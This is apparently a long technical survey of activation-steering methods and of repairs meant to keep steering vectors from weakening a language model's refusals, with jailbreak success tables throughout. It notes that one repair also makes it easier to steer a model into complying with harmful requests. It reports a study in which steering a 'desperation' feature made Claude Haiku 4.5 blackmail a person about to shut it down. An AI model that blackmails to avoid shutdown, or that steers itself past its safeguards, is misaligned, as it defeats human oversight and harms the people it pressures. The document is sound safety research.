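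Wang and colleagues' formula for the last step also adds the decoder bias, b_dec. This is odd for a vector that represents a difference, because the bias is in both reconstructions and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The bias is also the same for every target behaviour. In the example, a bias of (0, 2, 0) would change the vector to (4.22, 2.96, 0) and triple the push towards instructions. Anyone reusing the method should check whether the released code includes this term and compare vectors with and without it.

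### More safety, at a higher cost in mathematics

Wang and colleagues tested the method on two versions of Gemma-2-9B and on Llama-3.1-8B. Their safety score is the average of two tests. One covers nine kinds of unsafe content and 48 jailbreaks, and the other has the model continue text openings that tend to draw out toxic output. They compared their vector with one from contrastive activation addition, rescaled to the same length. Besides MMLU, their tests of general ability included GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

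| Model | Steering | Safety | MMLU | GSM8K | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, pretrained | None | 59.97 | 62.34 | 67.55 | 44.73 |
| | Contrastive vector | 79.88 | 61.35 | 68.54 | 44.76 |
| | Target atoms | 83.45 | 62.35 | 65.05 | 43.90 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | None | 83.89 | 72.06 | 75.66 | 51.04 |
| | Contrastive vector | 95.12 | 70.77 | 75.21 | 50.47 |
| | Target atoms | 97.56 | 70.27 | 71.65 | 49.12 |
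| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 59.08 | 58.10 | 43.97 | 35.37 |
| | Contrastive vector | 70.74 | 57.64 | 44.35 | 35.29 |
| | Target atoms | 72.23 | 58.29 | 39.35 | 33.85 |

Target atoms made all three models safer than the contrastive vector did, but the general average was also lower in all three. Wang and colleagues nevertheless present the method as giving finer control with fewer side effects.

The published average makes changes in accuracy look smaller than they are, because it adds a fluency score of about 4 or 5 to two percentages and divides by three. Fluency barely affects the result. On the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the two methods differ by 1.35 points on this average but by 2.03 points on the average of MMLU and GSM8K alone.

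Almost all of the extra loss is in mathematics. Target atoms scored 3.5 to 5 points below the contrastive vector on GSM8K, while on MMLU they scored slightly higher in two of the three models. This may be because solving a word problem requires generating many steered tokens, and an error in any of them can make the answer wrong.

We can't tell from these numbers which method is more precise, because target atoms also had the larger effect on safety. Wang and colleagues found that when they steered at different layers, stronger effects on safety came with greater losses in general ability, so the loss in mathematics could be due to the stronger effect. A fairer comparison would be to increase the strength of the contrastive vector until the instruction-tuned Gemma model also reached 97.56 on safety, and then compare the GSM8K scores.

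The filter was also less selective than the word "atom" suggests, because the researchers set both thresholds at the top 35% mark for the main results. The vector could therefore combine thousands of features from a large dictionary. In the pretrained Gemma model, a simpler SAE baseline adapted from AxBench scored higher than the contrastive vector on both safety (80.98) and general ability (45.33). In the other two models, its average general-ability score was lower than the contrastive vector's.

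None of the general tests measured over-refusal, so a model that had started refusing harmless requests could still have scored well. The safety score can also be misleading at extreme strengths. Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the vector from −10 to 10 on the instruction-tuned Gemma model. A negative strength should make the model less safe, and the share of attacks it resisted did fall as low as 16.6%. Below −8, however, the share jumped to 100% because the model was repeating harmless tokens instead of answering. The researchers recommend strengths between 0 and 6, although fluency already dropped sharply above 5.

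The method needs few examples. With only four contrast pairs, the pretrained Gemma model's score on the jailbreak test rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. Below 32 pairs, though, the plain contrastive vector did slightly better on that test, perhaps because firing frequencies are unreliable when calculated from so few answers. Steering Target Atoms also had limited success in changing a model's tendency to seek power.

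A more basic limitation is that the method needs an SAE for the right model and layer. When Wang and colleagues did this work, SAEs were publicly available for only three layers of the instruction-tuned Gemma model. They found none for the reasoning model whose chains of thought they wanted to shorten, so they used an ordinary contrastive vector instead.

### From labels to measured effects

Early work on SAE steering chose features by their labels. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic amplified a feature that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to talk about the bridge. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (Durmus et al., 2024) then examined features related to social bias, including one labelled "gender bias awareness". Its appendix includes a prompt that asked the model to continue "I asked the nurse a question, and". Even without steering, the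 model's continuations included both "she" and "he", so detecting a change in bias requires many answers, whereas a few are enough to show that a model has become preoccupied with a bridge.

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy proposed SAE-targeted steering the same year. According to Morise, it learns a general map from added vectors to the changes they cause in SAE features. A designer can use the map to predict these changes and look for a vector that changes the wanted feature a lot and the others little. This lets the designer account for side effects when choosing the vector, provided that the SAE has features for the behaviours that need protection.

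Results since then have been mixed. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, simple methods often steered better than SAEs in AxBench. Steering with SAE features can also greatly reduce a model's capabilities, as it did for the "motivational" Llama model in *Mind the Performance Gap*. Korznikov and colleagues' "Portugal" feature showed that steering with a feature can have harmful effects even when its label sounds harmless.

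Some of these disappointing results come from choosing the wrong features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, note that researchers usually choose features by the input that activates them, which does not fully describe how the features affect the output. They instead change a feature and check whether the model's next-token probabilities shift. A feature can fail this test even if it reliably detects a concept, much as linear probes in AxBench detected concepts well but steered poorly.

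Morise chooses features by how well they distinguish two sets of texts. Suppose a feature fires with probability p in the target texts and q in the starting texts. Its score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) measures uncertainty. The score is the average amount of information that the feature's firing or silence gives about which set a text came from. It treats rare features differently from the frequency threshold in Steering Target Atoms. If a feature fires on 11% of one set and 1% of the other, it provides about 0.037 bits. A feature that fires on 55% and 45% provides only 0.007 bits, although the difference in frequency is also ten percentage points.

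The method then builds a vector by adding one feature at a time. At each step, it predicts how much each remaining feature would reduce the total divergence from the target texts, given the features already in the vector. To make this prediction, it passes the decoded vector back through the SAE's encoder, which shows what other features the vector would activate. Morise also limits how far the vector may move activations away from a reference set of texts, and the method skips any feature that would exceed this limit.

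To test this, Morise asked Llama-3.1-8B to write a question about a given topic without specifying what kind, so the steering vector had to determine whether the model asked about causes, consequences, alternatives or one of four other aspects. A judge model classified 200 questions for each vector and strength. At the best strengths, the intended kind made up more than 90% of the questions for four of the seven vectors, about 70% for two and about 60% for the last. The method did better than an earlier SAE-based one on all but one kind of question, and it also worked on Gemma-2-9B.

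Fluency and format still got worse at high strengths, and sooner for questions about causes and about evidence. The judge scored no other behaviours, so the experiment shows that the vectors separate seven closely related targets but provides little evidence about side effects outside that group. The reference set was also narrow, pooling questions of the different kinds, so the budget limited departures from question-like text rather than from ordinary language.

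### A narrower place to intervene

Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas apply SAEs to attention queries instead of the residual stream. A query is the list of numbers that an attention head uses to compute how much weight to give each earlier token. Changing the query alters what the head retrieves, but the head can still only output a weighted average of information from those tokens, whereas a vector added to the residual stream isn't limited to that information.

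They train one SAE per attention head and compute a prototype c_k for each kind of output, such as "short path" or "safe path" in a maze task. The prototype is the average of the SAE's feature activations over examples of that kind. To steer, the program starts with the feature activations z of the model's own answer and moves them in small steps to increase

log P(T | z), where P(k | z) = exp(−|z − c_k|²) / Σ_j exp(−|z − c_j|²)

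and T is the target. Working out the gradient gives 2(c_T − Σ_k P(k | z) c_k). Each step therefore points from a weighted average of all the prototypes towards the target's prototype. As z approaches the target, P(T | z) approaches 1 and the steps shrink to nothing. A fixed steering vector, by contrast, pushes just as hard on an answer that already has the desired property.

Steering the residual stream at layer 17 changed the activations in later layers 10 to 100 times as much as steering the queries at that layer did. That ratio depends on what counts as equal strength at two different places in the model, so it is better to compare the methods by their success on the maze task. On that task, query steering achieved comparable control while changing the next-token probabilities much less. The change in probabilities includes both wanted and unwanted effects, so a smaller change for the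 same success should mean fewer side effects in total, though it does not identify which behaviours changed.

### Forecasting what a feature will do

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features, too many to try steering with each one. Researchers have therefore looked for quick measurements that could predict which features will work well. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) measured the effects of 300 features in each of four models and tried to predict them from the features' properties.

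Duan added each feature's decoder direction to the last token of many short Wikipedia passages. (The other common method, clamping, sets the feature to a fixed value. Clamping to 5 strengthens a feature that reads 0 but weakens one that reads 8, so a single setting can push in opposite directions on different texts.) Two measurements describe how clean the steering was:

- **Stability** is how consistently the feature changes the scores of possible next tokens. Duan takes the average change over all passages and computes the cosine between it and the change on each passage.
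- **Collateral spread** is the number of SAE features in a later layer whose activation changes by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in the token scores. If a feature moves 30 later features and changes the scores by 2 units, its spread is 15.

The predictors included how closely other features' decoder directions crowd the feature's own, how often the feature is active alongside other features, and which tokens its direction would promote if it went straight to the output. Together they predicted both measurements better than a feature's typical activation or firing frequency did. Duan then used the predictions to pick features that should steer cleanly and compared them, on new passages, with features that should not.

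| Model | More stable? | Less collateral spread? | Most informative predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | Yes | Yes | Crowding of decoder directions |
| Pythia-70M | Yes | Not confirmed | Direct effect on tokens, for collateral spread |
| Gemma-2-2B | No | Partly | Geometry of the encoder |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Yes | Geometry and direct effect on tokens |

The forecasts therefore work to some extent, but an operator would have to refit them for each model, which requires first steering with a few hundred features. When Duan replaced the Llama model's SAEs with others four times as large, the properties still predicted the effects, but selecting features by those properties helped less consistently.

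Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, studied crowding in more detail. For features connected with refusal, they looked for the smallest steering strength that raised the refusal rate by ten percentage points on 100 safety-related prompts. Features whose decoder directions had many close neighbours generally needed less strength. The table gives the rank correlation between crowding (the average cosine with the 50 nearest directions) and the strength required.

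| Model | Layer, as share of depth | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | −0.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 85% | −0.51 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48% | −0.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 86% | −0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | −0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72% | −0.22 |

At 92% of Gemma-2-2B's depth, the relationship disappeared, and much of the steered text was incoherent. On Qwen3-8B, crowding helped predict whether a feature could reach the threshold at all, but not how much strength it needed. Even in the best cases, the measure could rank features but not determine what strength to use. The results are also noisy because the keyword search used to identify refusals missed more than 40% of them.

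Khan and colleagues suggest that a crowded feature needs little strength to steer because adding its direction also activates its neighbours, many of which also promote refusal. The same overlap could cause side effects when the neighbours represent something else. The easiest features to steer may therefore be the least precise, although the lower strength they need would partly offset this. In a hypothetical case, a crowded feature that needs a strength of 2 and has a cosine of 0.6 with an unrelated neighbour would shift that neighbour by 1.2, while an isolated feature that needs a strength of 5 and has a cosine of 0.2 with its nearest neighbour would shift it by 1.0. Khan and colleagues left side effects for later work. Applying Duan's measure of collateral spread to their features, each at the lowest strength that works, would show whether the overlap or the difference in strength has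 the larger effect.

### Two features for green

A feature's connections to later features can also reveal what it does. In Anthropic's May 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. The features look alike by the usual standards, since both respond to text about the colour green and both directly promote tokens such as "green". Both are also active when a model is asked for the colour of grass. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

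The feature that mattered feeds later features for naming colours, including one for producing the word "green". The other feeds later features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character codes that web pages use. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green and suppressed the second feature, the model's answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue).

A test of whether connections help more generally used ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates, and the position of the correct one was scored from 0 (first) to 1 (last), so random guessing would average 0.5.

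| Information about each feature | Average position |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| These texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| These texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did barely better than chance when given only the activating texts, the usual basis for a label. Connections helped, but a score of 0.355 in a group of four still puts the correct feature slightly below second place on average. Ten groups are too few for a precise estimate, and the researchers present the work as preliminary.

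Choosing the wrong feature can have more serious consequences than a wrong colour. The same researchers tested several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a scenario that gives an AI assistant the means to blackmail the person who is about to shut it down. Haiku normally recognises the test and refuses to take part. Most of the features connected to later features about discussing desperation, but one connected to features about acting on it. Steering with that feature made the model blackmail the person, while steering with the others did not. An operator who chose a "desperation" feature by its label, perhaps to write more convincing fiction, could not have distinguished this one from the others by the texts that activate it.

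### Neurons as ready-made steering vectors

Every MLP neuron's output vector, w_out, is a candidate steering vector, so a model has hundreds of thousands of them. *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed*, on the website Neuron Persona Library, catalogues the model's replies to "Who are you?" when each neuron's output vector was added, and again when it was subtracted. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, about 4%, the model described itself as someone or something other than an AI. When the vector of one neuron in layer 7 was added, it answered, "I am a smallpox virus."

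The steering was very strong. The program first scaled each vector to 1.25 times the typical activation length, and reduced it only if the reply was incoherent. At that initial length, a vector perpendicular to the activation makes up 61% of the squared length of their sum. The results show that single neurons can have striking effects at extreme strengths, but the experiment used only one prompt, and a model labelled the replies. Repeating it with random vectors of the same length would show how many of the personas depend on the neuron.

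Nous Research's *Model Neuroscience* proposes contrastive neuron attribution, which uses contrasting texts to choose neurons, much as other methods use them to compute a vector. It builds on Arora and colleagues' finding that small groups of neurons can account for a model's behaviour on a task. The method is meant to avoid the problems of SAEs, which are expensive to train and sensitive to noise, and of ordinary steering vectors, which are hard to control.

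The most direct evidence comes from the second part of *Returning to the Neuron Basis*, in which Shone and Dunlap compare neurons with trained steering methods and classifiers. They choose neurons without labelled examples, using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. Both draw on the passages that activate each neuron most, an automated description of the neuron, and the concepts that its output vector represents. In open-weight models, the selected neurons' output vectors steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

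An operator also has some choice about which layer to add the vector to. In the first part of the study, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. A vector from a neuron in a late layer could therefore be useful in an earlier one, where more layers remain to process it.

Two vectors that steer equally well can have different side effects, as the two hallucination vectors in SteeringSafety showed. Whether each neuron has a single function is disputed, but resolving that dispute would not settle what side effects come from steering with a neuron's output vector, w_out. Normally, the neuron adds w_out only in contexts that activate it. Steering that adds αw_out to every token does so regardless of context, so steering with the "John" neuron's vector would promote the name even in a recipe or a tax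 form, where the neuron would normally be inactive.

An operator could keep the condition by multiplying the neuron's own activation instead. If the activation is a on some token and the program multiplies it by m, the change in the residual stream is

(m − 1) a w_out

Multiplication changes nothing where the neuron is inactive, so most tokens stay as they were. But it also cannot introduce a behaviour there, and a large multiplier could still cause side effects in every context where the neuron is active. To compare the two methods, a researcher could adjust α and m until both had the same effect on the target, then score the other behaviours in Ong and colleagues' matrix.

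## Removing unwanted components and training for protection

The methods in the previous section build a narrow vector from small parts. An operator can also start with an ordinary steering vector and either subtract the part that causes a side effect or adjust the whole vector until the side effect shrinks. Another option is to train the model to tolerate steering better. Most of this work tries to protect one behaviour, the refusal of harmful requests, because steering vectors meant for harmless purposes often weaken it.

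### Subtracting a known direction

The simplest repair is a projection. If w is a direction of length one that the operator wants to protect, the repaired vector is

v' = v − (v · w) w

Suppose v has length 10 and a cosine of 0.3 with w. Adding v moves the activation 3 units along w. Subtracting 3w from v removes this movement and leaves a vector of length √(100 − 9), or 9.54. Its cosine with v is 0.954, so it should still steer towards the target. The repair changes v more when the overlap is larger. If v and w had a cosine of 0.9, the repaired vector would have a cosine of only 0.44 with v.

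Projection protects only the directions an operator can identify. Suppose v also pushes the activation 3 units along another direction, u. If u is perpendicular to w, subtracting 3w leaves that push unchanged. If u and w have a cosine of 0.5, the push falls to 1.5, and if their cosine is −0.5, it rises to 4.5. Protecting one behaviour can therefore worsen the side effect on another.

Li and colleagues found that subtracting the best-known refusal direction reduced the damage but did not reliably restore safety. This may be because refusal depends on several directions. Hahm and colleagues taught a model invented characters with two traits, and subtraction also failed to separate those traits.

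An operator can instead use a sample of prompts to estimate what to protect. *SARSteer* (2025) does this for models that take audio as input, where a vector meant to strengthen refusals can also make the model refuse harmless requests. The method collects activations from a set of safe queries (100, for example) and finds the directions along which these activations vary most. It then removes the refusal vector's components along those directions.

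*AlphaSteer* (2025) replaces the fixed refusal vector with a matrix that computes a different addition for each activation h:

addition = Δ P h

The matrix P removes the directions that harmless activations use, so Ph is close to zero for a harmless prompt and the program adds almost nothing. Training then sets Δ so that ΔPh is close to the refusal direction for harmful prompts. SARSteer still adds its repaired vector to harmless prompts. Both methods depend on a sample that resembles the harmless prompts people will send.

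### Learning which direction to remove

*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) describes constrained ablation for safe steering. This method subtracts one direction, r, from the steering vector and rescales the result to the vector's original length. It learns r using three losses. The paper abbreviates the method's name to CAST, which also stands for conditional activation steering, an unrelated method.

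**The safety loss** measures whether steering makes refusals of harmful requests less likely. Let R be a set of tokens common in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". If p gives the unsteered model's probabilities and q the steered model's, then

D_R(p‖q) = Σ_{s in R} p(s) log [p(s)/q(s)]

The loss is the average of this quantity over the first four tokens of the unsteered model's answers. Suppose "cannot" is the only token in R and has a probability of 0.6 without steering. The loss is 0.42 if steering lowers that probability to 0.3, and −0.17 if steering raises it to 0.8. Because the loss can be negative, training can make the model more cautious than it was before steering.

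**The effect loss** measures how much the repaired vector's effect differs from the original's on prompts that bring out the target behaviour. It is the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities when steered with each vector, over the whole vocabulary and the first 16 tokens.

**The false-refusal loss** also uses D_R, on harmless requests that sound harmful. It swaps the two models so that p is the steered model, so it penalises any rise in refusals.

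Training minimises the safety loss while keeping the effect loss below a limit ε and the false-refusal loss at or below zero. To do this, it combines them into one quantity:

L_safety + λ_e (L_effect − ε) + λ_f L_false

The program alternates between two updates. The primal update moves r a small step in the direction that lowers the combined loss. The dual update adjusts the weights, raising each one while its limit is broken and lowering it otherwise:

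λ_e ← max(0, λ_e + η (L_effect − ε))

For Qwen2.5-7B, Li and Kasneci set the limit on the effect loss, ε, to 0.003 and the step size η to 0.25, and started the weight λ_e at 0.4. If the effect loss were 0.043, one dual update would raise λ_e to 0.41. The weight would keep rising, putting more emphasis on preserving the steering effect, until the loss fell below ε. The procedure takes about 90 minutes on one data-centre GPU for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

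They tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness, using plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak, three of which were adaptive attacks that training had not included. The table gives the mean attack success rate at a steering strength of 1, with the rate for the worst combination of vector and attack in brackets.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
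| Unsteered | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Constrained ablation | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

The repaired vectors also kept most of their effect on the target. A judge model scored open-ended answers for the intended behaviour, and the change in score averaged 105% of the change from the original vectors on Qwen2.5-7B, 113% on Llama and 88% on Qwen2.5-14B. On Qwen2.5-14B, it fell to about 75% when the vector was added instead of subtracted. The refusal rate for ordinary instructions barely changed, and the rate for borderline requests stayed within 3.2 percentage points of its unsteered level.

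Both limits were necessary. When Li and Kasneci trained without them on Llama's corrigibility vector, false refusals rose by 50 points and the model became less corrigible instead of more. Adjusting the limit on the effect loss, ε, also lets an operator trade some control for safety. For power-seeking on Qwen2.5-14B, the original vector raised the behaviour score by 1.64 points. With ε at 0.001, the repaired vector raised it by 1.52 points, and attack success was 2.7 points below the unsteered rate. Loosening ε to 0.01 lowered attack success by only another 1.3 points and reduced the increase in behaviour score to 0.65 points.

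Li and Kasneci report that attack success, averaged over the three vectors, stayed within 5 points of the unsteered rate for every model, attack and strength. Individual vectors sometimes did worse at higher strengths. At a strength of 1.5, Llama's repaired corrigibility vector raised attack success by 12.5 points with one jailbreak template and 10.8 with another, compared with 47.2 and 47.7 points for the original vector.

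Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector is largely separable from the useful part. As support, they report that removing two, four or eight learned directions gave no better trade-off than removing one. But the repair seems to do more than remove an unwanted push. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding the repaired vectors made one of the unseen attacks succeed 19 points less often than on the unsteered model, and subtracting them made it succeed 32 points less often. Subtracting the vectors would have reversed a linear push towards refusal, so some of the added caution must come from nonlinear processing in later layers.

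A direction learned for one target behaviour can partly be reused for others. Directions learned for different behaviours had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84. Li and Kasneci averaged the three directions for Qwen2.5-7B and removed the average from a sycophancy vector. Steering with the resulting vector raised attack success by 4.7 points, compared with 10.6 for the original. Removing a direction learned specifically for the sycophancy vector lowered attack success to 5.5 points below the unsteered rate.

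### Adjusting every entry of the vector

Constrained ablation can only subtract one direction and rescale. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, let every entry of the vector change. Training starts from the original vector v_A and minimises

|z(x_A; v) − z(x_A; v_A)|² + λ |z(x_B; v) − z(x_B; 0)|²

Here z(x; v) is the activation at a later layer, on the last token of prompt x, under steering with v. The first term preserves the original vector's effect on ordinary prompts x_A. The second makes the model process harmful prompts x_B as if there were no steering. Training holds the length of v fixed so that it can't reduce the second term by shrinking the vector. The method needs 32 prompts of each kind and takes minutes.

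The two terms conflict because the program adds the same vector to both kinds of prompt. If the intervening layers were linear, v would shift the later activation by the same amount a on every prompt. The first term would pull a towards the original shift a_A, and the second towards zero. The best compromise would be a = a_A/(1 + λ). At λ = 15, a value Aravindan and colleagues recommend, this is one-sixteenth of the original shift. The method can therefore succeed only if the model processes the vector differently on harmful and harmless prompts.

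How well OPIUM works depends on the model and on the layer at which training compares activations. A corrigibility vector raised Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate from 28.7% to 45.0%. OPIUM lowered it to between 26.6% and 34.1% across the four comparison layers tested, and only two of them brought it below the unsteered rate. On Llama-3.1-8B, the unsteered rate was 25.6%, and the rate with OPIUM was below 20% for all three comparison layers. Aravindan and colleagues have no principled way to choose the layer, so an operator would have to test several.

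They also used OPIUM in reverse, to stop a refusal vector from making the model refuse harmless requests. On Qwen2.5-7B, the original refusal vector lowered attack success from 32.5% to 14.1%, but the share of harmless requests that got a full answer fell from 56.3% to 38.4%. OPIUM raised that share to 61.3%, but attack success rose to 27.5%, so the repaired vector kept only about a quarter of the original's reduction in attack success.

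Steering should sometimes change the protected behaviour. For example, a vector that makes a model answer in French should also make it refuse in French. But the second term pulls the activations on harmful prompts towards those of the unsteered model, which refuses in English. Aravindan and colleagues say language steering is one case where their method may fail.

### Removing the most sensitive directions

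The curvature method of Azizi and colleagues does not require a list of behaviours to protect. It subtracts the 15 "sharp" directions to which the model's output is most sensitive, on the theory that these directions cause erratic changes largely unrelated to the target.

To find these directions, the researchers choose a token y that signals the target behaviour. For refusal this is "I", as in "I can't help with that." The loss is L(v) = −log p(y | x; αv), averaged over 12 prompts. The steering Hessian is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the entries of v. Moving v a distance δ along an eigenvector e_i with eigenvalue λ_i changes the loss by about ½λ_iδ², in addition to the change its slope predicts. For δ = 0.2, this extra change is 1.0 if the eigenvalue is 50 and 0.02 if it is 1. Across the 36 conditions tested, the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue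 the researchers found ranged from 50 to 3,727.

A model with 4,096 entries per activation has a steering Hessian with almost 17 million entries. The program avoids computing them by using the Lanczos method, which needs only the product of the matrix with a few chosen vectors u. Two gradients are enough to estimate each product:

Hu ≈ [∇L(v + εu) − ∇L(v − εu)] / 2ε

where ε is now a small step. This takes about 40 seconds per layer on one workstation GPU.

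The repaired vector points in almost the same direction as the original but can affect generated text very differently. When Azizi and colleagues tried to strengthen refusals of harmful requests in Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary vectors lowered the refusal rate from 78% to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer. With the sharp directions removed, the vectors raised the rate to between 88% and 98%. Reversing the sign of the ordinary vector gave only 68% at a layer where the repaired vector reached 98%.

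That experiment targeted refusal, so the result mainly shows better control of refusal. The evidence on side effects is more limited. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, Qwen2.5-7B's false refusal rate was 4% unsteered, 16% with the ordinary vector and 11% with the repaired one. With stronger steering, the repair reduced outright refusals of these requests from 53% to 6%. On Llama, the repaired vector also shifted next-token probabilities away from the unsteered model's by only a quarter to a third as much as the ordinary vector did, which limits the possible side effects.

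Removing the sharp directions also helps someone who wants to weaken refusals, so it does not make a vector safe. When the researchers subtracted refusal vectors to make Qwen2.5-7B comply with harmful requests, the vector without the sharp directions prevented full refusals in 80% of cases, compared with 68% for the ordinary vector.

They also compared the sharp directions with the directions along which activations vary most on ordinary text. At the layer they checked, the two sets overlapped no more than random sets would, and subtracting the high-variance directions weakened the steering effect. Methods such as *SARSteer* therefore call for caution, because the directions with the most variation aren't necessarily the ones where a push does the most damage.

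### Training a model to ignore steering on ordinary prompts

Training can also change the model instead of the vector. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, developed an early method of this kind, KL-then-steer. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B while adding randomly chosen steering vectors to its activations, and trained the steered model to give the same answers as the original, unsteered one. The loss is the average over vectors v of

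KL(steered model's probabilities ‖ original model's probabilities)

The vectors came from contrasting unpleasant concepts, such as crime, with harmless ones, such as tennis. The researchers used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds to them the product of small trained matrices.

After this training, steering still affected the model's answers to jailbreaks but did less damage elsewhere. In theory, the training could have taught the model to ignore steering altogether. It didn't because the training prompts were ordinary questions, which look very different from jailbreaks. The table shows results with a vector meant to make the model more cautious. A prefilling attack supplies the opening of a harmful answer and lets the model continue. MT-Bench gives answers to 80 open-ended questions a quality score out of 10.

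| Model | Strength | Jailbreak success | Prefilling success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | −0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| After KL-then-steer | −0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| Original | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| After KL-then-steer | −0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 5.17 |

At the higher strength, training recovered half a point of answer quality without changing either attack success rate, but quality was still well below the unsteered score. The paper's main reported result is that its best method, which also included fine-tuning on preferences between safe and unsafe answers, prevented 44% of jailbreaks. In the published table, however, this combination lowered jailbreak success from 20.3% to 13.5%, a reduction of about a third. Preference fine-tuning with light steering but without KL-then-steer reached 13.4%, with slightly lower answer quality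 (6.17 instead of 6.30).

Stickland and colleagues also steered the same fine-tuned model with a vector against sycophancy, so that it would rely less on answers suggested by the user. At each strength, it followed fewer suggestions and gave more correct answers than the original model did. One round of training can therefore help with vectors that an operator builds later.

### Replacing the block where steering happens

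*STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces one MLP block with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The transcoder computes many features from the block's input, most of them inactive, and uses them to approximate the block's output. Steering then changes some of these features instead of the residual stream.

Their method, Supervised Transcoder Replacement, trains the transcoder together with a temporary steering vector u and leaves the rest of the model fixed. The loss has three parts with equal weight:

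−log U(αu) + K_B(αu) + ⅓ [K_A(0) + K_B(0) + K_G(0)]

U is the probability that the model chooses the target answer from two options, so the first part keeps the transcoder steerable. K is the average KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and the original model's. The second part keeps K small on harmful requests (B) while steering is on. The third part keeps K small with steering off, on target questions (A), harmful requests and general text (G). After training, the researchers discard u, freeze the transcoder, and build steering vectors by ordinary methods from 256 of its features.

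They steered three models towards corrigibility and measured attack success on 1,073 harmful requests from collections they had not used in training. Each cell gives the rate in the original model, then the rate with the replacement.

| Steering | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4%, 10.9% | 17.2%, 16.3% | 10.9%, 11.1% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 45.9%, 14.5% | 25.8%, 14.4% | 32.8%, 12.3% |
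| Vector trained only on the target | 42.5%, 14.4% | 20.4%, 15.4% | 35.0%, 12.9% |
| OPIUM | 38.9%, 13.8% | 17.4%, 16.5% | 26.3%, 12.4% |

The replacement removed most of the damage on both Gemma models, even for methods that don't try to protect refusals. OPIUM, which does try, worked well by itself on Llama but poorly on Gemma. The comparison may understate how well OPIUM works, because Yu and colleagues fitted its vectors at a strength of 1 but used them at 2, while Aravindan and colleagues used the same strength for both.

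Steering also became weaker in some of the modified models. Yu and colleagues report corrigibility gains relative to the original unsteered model, but the replacement raises corrigibility even without steering. Relative to each model's own unsteered score, contrastive activation addition raised corrigibility by 3.2 points in the original Gemma-3-4B and by 1.0 with the replacement. The gain fell from 6.4 to 3.0 points on Llama and from 8.3 to 5.9 on Gemma-3-12B. Some of the improvement in safety may therefore come from weaker steering. This can't explain every result, because the vector trained only on the target raised corrigibility by 5.5 points in the modified Llama but lowered it by 2.6 in the original.

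Training the model makes steering less convenient. A steering vector for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, while the main matrices of the model's 131,072-feature transcoder have more than a billion. When an operator turns steering off, the model also remains slightly different from the original unless the software switches back to the original block. Yu and colleagues trained and tested every replacement with corrigibility as the target, so an operator with another target might have to train a new one.

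### Protection for behaviours nobody listed

Several of these repairs worked on attacks or datasets that training had not included, but the behaviour they protected was still the refusal of harmful requests. Li and Kasneci also tested some abilities that their training did not protect. On Llama-3.1-8B, adding the three original vectors lowered accuracy on the GSM8K math problems by 5.6 to 6.8 percentage points, and adding the repaired vectors lowered it by 6.2 to 7.2 points. On a test of following precise instructions, the power-seeking vector lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by 1.3 points before the repair and 4.2 points after it. Most other differences were small and went in both directions, so constrained ablation neither protected these abilities nor consistently harmed them.

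Li and Kasneci also repaired a vector for short answers on Qwen2.5-7B. The original raised attack success by 8.0 points, while the repaired version lowered it by 12.3 and shortened answers just as much. They did not test whether the model still gave examples or took initiative, the behaviours that Ong and colleagues saw decline most when they steered a model towards minimal answers. None of the three losses protects either behaviour on ordinary requests, and the effect loss may preserve their decline because it keeps the output close to what the original vector produces.

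A longer list of protected behaviours would leave less of the vector. If an operator subtracts several directions that are perpendicular to one another and have cosines c_i with v, the share of its length that remains is

√(1 − Σ_i c_i²)

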